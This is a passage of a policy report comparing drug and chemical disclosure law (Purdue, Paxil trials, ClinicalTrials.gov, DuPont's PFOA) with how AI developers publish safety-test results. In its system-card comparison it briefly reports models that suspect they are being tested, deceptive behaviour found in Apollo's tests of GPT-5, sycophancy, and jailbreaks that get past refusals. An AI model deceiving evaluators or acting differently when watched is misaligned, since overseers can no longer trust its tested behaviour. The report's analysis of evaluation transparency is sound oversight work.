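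Prosecutors had recommended felony charges against the three executives in a confidential 2006 memo, which the New York Times reported on in 2018. They wrote that Purdue had known of significant abuse of OxyContin in its first years on the market and had concealed it. Senior Justice Department officials did not support the charges. In the agreed statement, Purdue admitted only that supervisors in different parts of the company had received reports of abuse by March 2000. If the prosecutors were right, the company could have warned the public years earlier, but no jury tested their case.

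The *Non-Prosecution Agreement* from the US Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia barred Purdue from publicly contradicting the agreed facts, although the company could still dispute them in lawsuits brought by anyone other than the federal government. The agreement put those facts on the public record, but it did not prevent further crimes.

The US Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* describes the three conspiracy charges to which Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020. Between 2007 and 2017, the company marketed opioids to hundreds of prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect of prescribing without a legitimate medical purpose. It also misled the Drug Enforcement Administration about how well it kept its drugs off the illegal market, and paid kickbacks to prescribers and to an electronic health records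 company. None of these charges concerned hidden clinical results. Just as Purdue misled the agency about its safeguards, an AI developer could make false claims about the controls on its model while publishing every capability test it had run.

The court sentenced Purdue in April 2026. AP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026) reports that the criminal and civil penalties totalled $8.3 billion, but the government had agreed to collect only $225 million so that more money would go to settling other lawsuits. The judge, Madeline Cox Arleo, criticised the government for approving OxyContin and missing signs of abuse. TAG24's *Purdue Pharma sentenced ahead of bankruptcy as judge hears "heartbreaking" testimonies* reports that she also apologised on the government's behalf.

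The wider settlement took effect on 1 May 2026, according to Purdue Pharma's *Notice of Plan Effectiveness* (2026). It is worth at least $7.4 billion over 15 years, most of it from members of the Sackler family, who owned the company. The Supreme Court rejected an earlier version in 2024 because it would have shielded the family from lawsuits. A new company, Knoa Pharma, has taken over Purdue's business and is not allowed to market opioids.

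Disputes over the Sackler family's assets continue. In October a bankruptcy judge ruled that family members had broken the settlement's terms (Geoghegan, 2026, *Judge Backs Purdue Trusts, Orders Sackler Filings Withdrawn*). Later that month the court refused to halt the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, and the proceeds are to go to the settlement (Colliander, 2026, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*).

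Purdue and the Sacklers must also make public more than 30 million documents about their opioid business, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026). The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which runs the tobacco archive, and Johns Hopkins University will keep the documents. The two universities opened an Opioid Industry Documents Archive in March 2021 with emails, memos, sales reports and other papers from lawsuits (UCSF, 2021). In May 2026 the Purdue documents were not yet public, according to WTOP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* (2026).

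Purdue Pharma (2025) promised a repository larger than the entire tobacco collection, which has more than 93 million pages according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The two totals are not directly comparable, because Purdue's counts documents, which can each run to many pages. The archive will help historians and litigants, but it comes too late for doctors who were deciding what to prescribe in 2000.

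### What publication could have changed

The 2001 review of withdrawal symptoms provides the strongest case for requiring publication. If Purdue had been required to publish it, doctors would have had a correction within a year of the article, while sales representatives were still handing out copies. The advice would also have changed from stopping the drug at once to reducing the dose gradually. But withdrawal is a sign of physical dependence, which doctors expect in many long-term opioid patients and which is not the same as addiction, so even complete data from this study would not have shown how many patients became addicted.

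Publishing the extraction test would have given doctors direct evidence against the sales pitch. They might have been more careful with patients likely to misuse or sell the tablets, but they would have learned little about the risk to someone who swallowed the drug as prescribed.

Confidential reporting to the FDA did not protect doctors from the misleading article. The agency had known since 1997 that 26% of patients had symptoms during the breaks. When the Justice Department announced the 2007 plea, one of its senior officials accused Purdue of abusing an approval process that depends on manufacturers being "forthright in reporting clinical data", according to the US Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia (2007). Yet the agreed statement shows that Purdue gave the FDA more candid information than it later gave doctors. If the FDA had published the 1997 report, outside researchers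 could have compared it with the article, though they would still have had to notice the discrepancy and get doctors' attention.

Much of the fraud was false marketing, and public disclosure could only have made it easier to refute. Sales representatives made many of their claims in private conversations, where no editor or regulator could correct them. Misbranding was already a crime, but enforcement came late. In 2007 Purdue admitted to conduct that had begun in 1995.

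A duty to publish trial results would not have covered the label's claim about abuse, because Purdue had run no trial to support it. The FDA could have demanded a trial or removed the claim. A disclosure law could at least have exposed the lack of evidence if it had required Purdue to list the evidence for each safety claim and say where it had none. The same requirement would expose an AI developer that described a model as unlikely to help build a weapon without having tested whether it could.

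### The Porter and Jick letter

When nobody has done the necessary study, people may rely on weaker evidence instead. In January 1980 the New England Journal of Medicine published a letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who worked on a Boston project that monitored drug use in hospitals. They had searched their records for addiction among 11,882 patients who had received at least one narcotic, and found four reasonably well-documented cases among those with no history of addiction.

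The letter was five sentences long. Porter and Jick did not describe following patients after they left hospital, and did not study people who took opioids at home for months or years. Their figures therefore could not show how often long-term treatment for chronic pain leads to addiction, which doctors considering OxyContin for back pain or arthritis needed to know.

Other writers used the letter as if it answered that question. In 2017 a team that included David Juurlink, who later signed the request to retract the osteoarthritis article, published an analysis of 608 works that cited the letter. About 72% cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and about 81% did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. Citations rose after OxyContin came on the market. Retraction Watch reports that the journal has since added an editor's note to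 the letter.

Porter and Jick hid nothing, and anyone with access to a medical library could have read their letter in a minute. Many writers who cited it either had not read it or ignored its limits. Because the letter was published, the misuse could be detected, but nobody counted how often it had happened until 37 years later.

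## Laws that made drug and chemical companies report their findings

When Purdue decided in 2001 not to write up its withdrawal data, no American law required it to publish them. Congress created such a duty for trials of drugs and medical devices in 2007, after a dispute over an antidepressant. Since 1977, chemical companies have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they learn that a chemical poses a substantial risk.

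### The paroxetine trials

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold the antidepressant paroxetine as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain, with worldwide sales of nearly $5 billion in 2003. By early 2004, the press had obtained a confidential GSK memo about a trial that found no benefit for adolescents. The memo recommended that GSK "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" to limit the commercial damage.

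Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued the company that June. *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register* (Dyer, 2004) reports that he accused it of "repeated and persistent fraud" and of suppressing data from at least four trials in adolescents. According to Fox News' *GlaxoSmithKline Settles Paxil Related Suit*, his office alleged that GSK had run at least five studies of the drug in children and adolescents and released only one.

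Spitzer sued GSK under consumer-protection law because the company had no legal duty to publish its trial results. According to KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials*, he argued that it is wrong for a company to promote a drug as "remarkably" effective and safe while withholding information that challenges the claim. His case depended on a conflict between the marketing and the undisclosed results, so it would have been much weaker against a company that had made no such claims.

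GSK called the charges unfounded and settled in August for $2.5 million, less than five hours of paroxetine sales at the 2003 rate. A spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already released the data through posters, letters to health professionals and meetings. Even if it had, a doctor who missed the meeting had no list of GSK's trials to check for missing results.

The settlement created such a list for one company, GSK. Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure, Will Post Past Study Results* reports that GSK had until the end of 2005 to post summaries of all studies it had completed since 27 December 2000, along with older ones "likely to be material to a physician's medical judgment".

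### Registering a trial before its result is known

From 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required researchers to register a trial before enrolling participants if they wanted a member journal to publish the results, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*. A company that hoped to publish a good result in one of these journals therefore had to announce the trial before it knew the outcome. This let outsiders know that a trial had taken place, although the editors could not make anyone report a bad result.

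Section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 began requiring many trials to be registered, and results to be posted, on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website run by the National Library of Medicine. A federal rule that took effect on 18 January 2017 specified the details of these requirements.

The duty covers trials that assign people to a treatment, involve a product the FDA regulates and have a connection to the United States. It excludes the earliest drug trials, known as phase 1, and feasibility studies of devices. Sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and must normally post results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. The entry must describe the participants and include the number who dropped out, the results for each outcome specified in advance and the harms participants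 suffered.

Congress at first required companies to report trial results only for products the FDA had approved, which left out drugs that companies had abandoned. The requirement now applies whether or not the FDA approves the product and regardless of what the trial found, as National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains. In February 2020 a federal court extended it to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* puts the maximum fine at $10,000 a day.

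Erick Turner and colleagues had a complete list of trials to work from when they studied antidepressants in 2008. Companies must register with the FDA in advance any trial they intend to use to win approval, so the agency's files include the failures. Turner's team took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving more than 12,000 patients, and compared the FDA's verdict on each with what the journals had printed. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such comparisons, gives the counts:

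| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen positive results in 94% of them, while the FDA had judged 51% of the full set positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. A company may have held back a missing trial or a journal may have rejected it, and these counts can't distinguish the two. Either way, doctors can be badly misinformed even when a regulator has the results, as happened with Purdue's withdrawal data.

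A later study, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, extended the set to 105 trials. Ten negative trials appeared positive in print because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the trial's main outcome with a secondary one. Readers could detect the swap only if they knew which outcome the researchers had chosen beforehand. Registration therefore helps against misreported results as well as withheld ones, provided that the entry includes the planned main outcome.

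An AI developer could register a dangerous-capability evaluation in the same way. For example, before running its biology exercise on a new model, Anthropic would file the design and the score that would count as crossing the CB-2 threshold. Readers of the system card could then check the company's conclusion against that score. thezvi complained that they could not do this for Mythos 5.2.

A rule requiring tests to be registered in advance would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug trial takes months and involves hospitals, doctors and patients, so a sponsor can't easily run it in secret and register it afterwards. An AI developer can run an automated test in private, look at the score and then register the test as if it hadn't been run. Registration would be more reliable for tests that need many human participants or an outside evaluator, because more people would know when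 testing began.

### How many results are still missing

In 2026, nearly two decades after the Act, the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to be subject to the reporting requirement had no results on the website. "Far too often, companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results," its commissioner, Marty Makary, said in the announcement (FDA, 2026). On 30 March the agency had sent messages asking more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for more than 3,000 trials, to comply voluntarily.

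The true share of missing results is uncertain. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) cites an independent tracking tool's estimate of 21.5%. TranspariMED, which campaigns for the release of trial results, blames the drafting of the law, because the FDA has to search each trial's files to decide whether the duty to report applies. This makes it hard for the agency to punish anyone for failing to report.

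The FDA has seldom tried to enforce the rules on reporting clinical trial results. It first sends a pre-notice, a letter that invites the recipient to correct a possible violation. If that fails, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the recipient 30 days to act before fines become possible. By April 2026, it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. In July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page, which lists the formal notices, showed no fine against any of the eight recipients. In October, the agency sent two more formal notices, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

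When the agency did threaten fines, companies submitted their results. The first formal notice went to Acceleron Pharma in 2021 over a trial of a cancer drug it had abandoned. TechTarget reports that the results had been in a paywalled journal since 2019, but Acceleron added them to the website only after the threat. Ocugen received a notice in 2022 over a trial of a dry-eye drug that had missed its main goals, and it submitted the data within the 30-day deadline. Two cases are not much evidence, but they suggest that the agency could have obtained many missing results by sending letters that credibly threatened fines.

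Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to impose fines. The agency refused, citing its discretion over enforcement, but agreed to publish its pre-notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The FDA said it chose automated emails for its mass messages of 2026 because they needed fewer resources than reviewing trials one by one. TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, expects the emails to get hundreds of results reported, because similar reminders from regulators in Europe worked well. Christopher Morten, a law professor and the driving force behind the petition, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive".

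Registration puts trials on the public record whether or not their sponsors choose to publish, which has allowed outsiders to do some of the FDA's work. The Bennett Institute at Oxford runs a public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. The tracker is designed to name overdue trials and their sponsors, and to total the fines the government could have imposed. In *How to Get All Trials Reported*, Goldacre (2015) had called for this kind of audit and for holding individuals accountable for results they fail to report.

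A missing result does not prove that anyone hid it. TranspariMED considers deliberate concealment less of a problem in universities, where writing up a failed treatment does little for a researcher's career. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that reached their primary completion date between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in a registry, although 69% had been published in journals. The study included trials that the law did not cover, so these figures do not measure how many universities broke it.

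More trial results can go unreported because the law doesn't cover them than because sponsors break it. In October 2020, thirty British universities had 1,468 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov that had been completed more than 395 days earlier and had no summary results there. The researchers who counted them found that only four were subject to the American reporting duty, though they warned that that year's court ruling made this number too low. Most of those results would still have been missing if the law had been fully enforced.

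Companies do better when the FDA has asked for a particular study. The agency often approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further research. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news report from a professional society for regulatory staff, describes an analysis which found that companies had completed the required or promised work for nearly nine in ten of the drugs it covered, and had published the vast majority of the results. This may be because the FDA knows which studies it has ordered and from whom, but a company with an approved drug also has more to lose by annoying its regulator. An AI law could do the same by naming the evaluations that every frontier developer must run and report.

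### DuPont and the chemical in its workers' blood

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The company is exempt if it knows that the agency already has the information. Unlike the trial law, section 8(e) sets no fixed reporting date, and the company itself makes the first judgment about whether a finding is serious enough to report.

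Starting in 1951, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, which stays in the human body for years, to make Teflon-related products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 the company studied the blood of pregnant workers and their children and, according to the EPA, obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. DuPont did not tell the EPA about this finding. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reports that the company moved female employees out of the areas where it used PFOA and told them to consult doctors before becoming pregnant.

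DuPont also tested tap water near the plant. The EPA alleged that by 1987 the company understood that water in nearby homes contained more than one part per billion of PFOA, the limit DuPont had set for itself. Further tests in 1988 and 1991 confirmed this, and DuPont again did not report it.

In May 1997 the EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, under the terms of the plant's hazardous-waste permit. DuPont replied a month later without mentioning the 1981 blood results. This omission is the hardest to explain as a disagreement over what counts as a substantial risk, because the EPA had asked for all known toxicity information, not just alarming findings.

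The EPA learned of the blood results, which DuPont had not volunteered, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for residents suing the company over contaminated drinking water. Bilott had obtained company documents through the lawsuit. On 6 March 2001 he sent copies to the agency in a submission that ran to 951 pages, according to the exhibit list from EPA (2016). Litigation also brought out information that tobacco companies had not volunteered.

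The EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004. It alleged that DuPont still failed to report new blood tests of twelve people living near the plant after that. Their blood contained between 15.7 and 128 parts per billion of PFOA, compared with an average of about 5 in the general population. The EPA again learned of the tests from Bilott. During settlement talks, DuPont handed over 41 boxes of documents, in which the agency found three 1997 rat studies that it said the company should have reported.

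### A $10 million penalty for twenty years of silence

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental and educational projects. The case covered eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e). The penalty was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, and more than ten times its previous record under that section.

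In a memorandum defending the settlement, EPA (2013) calculated that the law allowed a penalty of up to $183.8 million for the 1981 blood results alone, based on 5,709 days at $25,000 and, after an inflation adjustment, 1,495 days at $27,500. DuPont paid less than 6% of that amount for all eight violations together.

The agency gave up most of the theoretical sum because it might have lost in court. The highest daily rate applied only if DuPont's silence had "directly disrupted" the EPA's work on the risk. DuPont was ready to argue that it had not, because the human results merely confirmed similar animal data the company had already submitted. If a judge had agreed, the maximum would have fallen to $6.1 million. DuPont could also have invoked the five-year time limit on civil penalties. If a judge had limited penalties to the five years before the complaint, the maximum would have been $16.6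 million, and a stricter reading of the time limit could have barred the charge altogether.

The charge about drinking water was weaker still, partly because of the EPA's own actions. In 1991 the agency had offered to limit penalties for chemical companies that disclosed old violations under a new programme. Over the following years it issued so many notices, waivers and amendments that the judge in DuPont's case said she had "great difficulty making sense" of them. DuPont could argue that the agency had waived its right to punish the omission.

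DuPont did not concede any of the facts. A spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from the EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). A company can use that defence under any reporting duty that depends on its judgment of its own findings. The sponsor of a drug trial can't use it, because it must report results whether they are good, bad or inconclusive.

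The EPA believed that the case had changed other companies' behaviour. It said that companies made significantly more submissions after it filed the first complaint, and that these included information they were not required to report. The agency was defending its settlement and gave no figures, but a sudden increase would suggest that other companies had also been holding back information.

Section 8(e) covers only information that a company "obtains". DuPont incurred its duty to report in 1981 by testing its workers' blood. A manufacturer that never took a sample would have had nothing to report, so one that expected bad results had a reason not to test. Section 904, the tobacco provision, has the same gap.

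For AI developers, legislators would also have to define when a company has obtained information. DuPont's scientists had to collect blood and send it to a laboratory, so somebody at the company knew there was a result. An AI developer stores huge numbers of its models' transcripts, and evidence of a dangerous ability could sit in them for months before anyone reads it. If the duty to report began only when an employee recognised the danger, a developer could delay it by reviewing fewer transcripts, but even a careful developer could unknowingly break the law if the duty began when the transcript was saved. A statute could avoid both problems by requiring developers to review transcripts on a fixed schedule and report what they find.

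## What AI developers publish about their safety tests today

Outsiders learn about AI safety tests mainly from the system cards that developers publish. No public register lists these tests and shows which results are overdue, as ClinicalTrials.gov does for drug trials. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. Developers still choose most of the tests and decide how much detail to give.

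### Late and missing documents in 2025

In 2025 three leading developers released models without an accompanying safety document. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and never published a system card for it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card on 20 August.

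Google defended the omission by calling its first release experimental, although the public could already use the model, and OpenAI defended its own by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That September, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that civil society groups feared Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was failing to keep its voluntary commitments "through a novel way to release new models". Developers could make the same arguments about a law that applies to "releases" of "frontier models" unless the law defines both terms.

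Google now publishes much more. For Gemini 4 Argon, which it opened to the public in October 2026, it published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi wrote "This is The Way" but criticised much of what the two documents contained.

Staged releases have made it harder to say when a safety document is late. Google announced Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, in late October. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that Google planned to give access at first only to some cyber defenders, and then to other trusted partners. Google made the model generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). A safety document published that day would have coincided with the general release but come after the first users got access.

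### Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compared

The table compares the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5. The last column describes OpenAI's practices in August 2025, which may have changed now that the company has moved on to GPT-6 Astra.

| | Anthropic: Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Google: Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | OpenAI: GPT-5 (August 2025) |
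|---|---|---|---|
| Safety document by the release date? | Yes, the same day | Dated the month of general release | Yes, the same day |
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
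| Numbers? | Yes | Yes, though thezvi often could not tell what they meant | Yes |
| Results without safeguards? | Yes, in the September card for Opus 5.5 | Yes, for cybersecurity tests of Carbon | Yes, from a version trained to refuse less |
| Outside testing? | Yes, with findings from METR | Yes, on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Yes, with findings from METR and Apollo Research, among others |
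| Unfavourable results? | Poor judgment in biology; frequent suspicion of being tested | Much greater awareness of being tested than before | Some deceptive behaviour in Apollo's tests |

A model may score low on a dangerous task because it can't do the task or because it refused. A jailbreak can get past a refusal, so developers also need to know what the model can do without safeguards. Anthropic used a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to test how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic reported in the Opus card that the variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Google removed Carbon's guardrails for its cybersecurity tests, in which the model scored 88.2% on finding flaws in real software.

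All three companies brought in outside testers, but the testers' findings can depend heavily on the company. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers, and thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research at Anthropic. Some of the supporting evidence came from Anthropic, including the claim that the model solved "a clear majority" of an internal set of research tasks. METR also tested an early version, which was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. thezvi got the impression that METR had been able to run few tests of its own.

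Developers can also influence when outsiders test, what they examine and what they publish, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits and places the best current practice at the first. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

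Anthropic and Google both disclose unfavorable results about their models, though these aren't always easy to find. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled biological weapons better than its predecessor but did worse on surveillance and influence operations, and Anthropic reported both results in the summary of the model's system card. Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro. thezvi accused it of choosing whichever comparison favored Argon, which would be a mild form of misdescribing research. His clearest example was the results on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

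In its model card, Google reported that the results of its red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave, "satisfied required launch thresholds". Readers can tell from that phrase that the model passed, but not what the thresholds were. thezvi made the same complaint about Anthropic's cybersecurity threshold, which the company says Mythos 5.2 did not reach. He asked what results would have led the company to conclude otherwise.

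Anthropic made a further disclosure about its models in a securities filing. In the card of 9 November, the company placed Mythos 5.2 below its threshold for speeding up AI research. The next day it updated its S-1, the document a company must file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In the update, it said it had met the threshold, according to thezvi.

The two statements can both be true, because the threshold covers acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects. In the S-1, the company said it had based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. A disclosure duty that applied only to individual models could produce verdicts like the one Anthropic published in the card, but leave out where the company thought its research was heading, which it told investors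 in the S-1.

### The count of Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. The Indian Express reports that nine of the 31, or 1.1% of all the releases, had results published at or before launch. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

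These percentages depend on a strict counting rule. SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a specific named model and a subject such as harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It accepted either a number or a substantive conclusion, but not a general statement that the company had trained or tested the model for safety. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. That leaves 13 that apparently had some disclosure but no result that met the rule.

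The researchers also did not count a main model's result for its other sizes and versions, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). This is reasonable for safety, since a small version may behave differently from a large one, but a company that tests only its flagship and releases ten variants gets credit for one release in eleven. Because companies name and divide their models differently, SemiAnalysis warned against ranking them by the percentages. Its sample also included 116 research models and 741 intended for products.

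The report gives no comparable figure for American developers, so it cannot show how far behind the Chinese companies are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety documents for some major launches, but nobody has applied the same count to all their model variants since 2021. They would probably also score well below 100% under the report's rules. Companies may have tested some models privately without publishing the results.

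SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Anthropic and Google both publish results on all three. The finding about Chinese developers does not depend on how SemiAnalysis counted variants.

China's rules may explain part of the difference. SemiAnalysis says the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess or publish the risks of a model's capabilities. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. If so, they would have little reason to publish tests that regulators don't require. Several people offered the Asia Society another explanation, that American restrictions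 on computing hardware leave Chinese laboratories with less capacity for testing.

Some testing in China takes place outside the companies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited developers to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026. It planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Registration was voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay away.

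Outsiders can also test many Chinese models without permission, because the developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In September 2026, Anthropic's red team published a test of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The team ran the model on 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal benchmark on exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 0% for GLM-5.2, the previous version of Z.AI's model.

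The public therefore learned about a dangerous ability in a Chinese model from an American competitor. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see Z.AI's models, and other researchers can't repeat the test exactly because the benchmark is internal. Anyone with enough hardware can still run GLM-5.3 on their own tests, but they can't run a closed model such as Mythos this way because its weights are private.

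### Three sets of grades

Three organisations assessed AI developers in December 2025, each using different evidence. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores companies out of 100 in its Foundation Model Transparency Index, based on what each discloses about its flagship model and how that model was made. The average across thirteen companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

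Safety tests account for only part of that score, because the index also covers training data, computing power and how people use the model. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, for example, credits DeepSeek with clarifying how it acquired data for one model, but faults it for not separating pages it collected itself from existing public datasets.

The second assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. A panel of independent experts graded eight companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic came first, narrowly ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

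The institute concluded that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible long-term plans for managing risk. The reviewers did commend some Chinese practices that the law requires, including content labelling and incident reporting, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. The evidence covers only the period up to 8 November 2025, so the grades do not reflect models or incidents from 2026.

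The third assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the twelve safety frameworks published at the time against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%.

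Low scores are unsurprising when a new industry is measured against practices that older industries developed over decades. As a fairer benchmark, Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice found anywhere in the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

How companies define acceptable risk is the weakest area for a disclosure law. Every company scored below 25% on this, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Many also avoided firm commitments by using phrases such as "may consider". Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but a regulator would struggle to prove a violation of such vague commitments.

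Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written commitments but did not check whether the companies kept them. A company that tests carefully but writes little would score badly. Most of the researchers work for SaferAI, which also wrote the risk management framework they took their criteria from.

The next table shows the first two assessments alongside the list of published frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three columns describe late 2025.

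| Developer | Published safety framework? | Transparency Index (out of 100) | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 46 | C+ |
| Google | Yes | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | Yes | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | No | 32 | D |
| Meta | Yes | 31 | D |
| Alibaba | No | 26 | D− |
| Mistral | No | 18 | Not graded |
| xAI | Yes | 14 | D |

DeepSeek scored higher than Meta and xAI for transparency, although it had no safety framework. It had published a lot about how it built its models, which helps researchers but doesn't show whether a model could help make a weapon. xAI had a safety framework but disclosed little else. Meta had scored 60 the year before, but in April 2025 it released Llama 4 without a detailed technical report like the one for Llama 3. The score of Mistral, the leading French developer, fell from 55 to 18.

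Meta, xAI and Mistral have released newer models since these assessments. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* lists Meta's Muse Wonder and xAI's Grok 4.7. The grades therefore show how each company behaved before California's publication duties took effect in 2026, and provide a baseline for judging whether those duties change that behavior.

### What a reader needs to judge a result

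A published score can be accurate but tell readers very little. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, lists what developers should publish about tests of chemical or biological dangers. The list includes what the test measures, how that relates to a real threat, how the graders marked the answers, which version of the model took the test and what tools it had. It also includes a human score for comparison and an explanation of how the result affected the developer's conclusion.

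Anthropic covers several of these points in its account of the biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, but it does not state what score would have counted as crossing the CB-2 threshold, an omission thezvi complained about.

Google reported that, when Carbon did coding work with the company's own teams, alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with its instructions fell by almost 80%. A fall of about that size could be from 1,000 alerts to 200 or from five to one. Google did not give the number of alerts or the amount of work, so readers can't tell how often the model still misbehaves.

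Differences in testing conditions also make it hard to compare companies. Google and Anthropic both use ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. Carbon scored 54.8%, and thezvi gives Mythos 5.2's result as 341 out of 869, or about 39%. He adds that some of the tasks are not solvable. Carbon may be better at this work, but the companies may also have used different subsets of tasks, given their models different tools or allowed them different amounts of time. Without those details, a regulator could not rely on the two percentages to tell which model was more dangerous.

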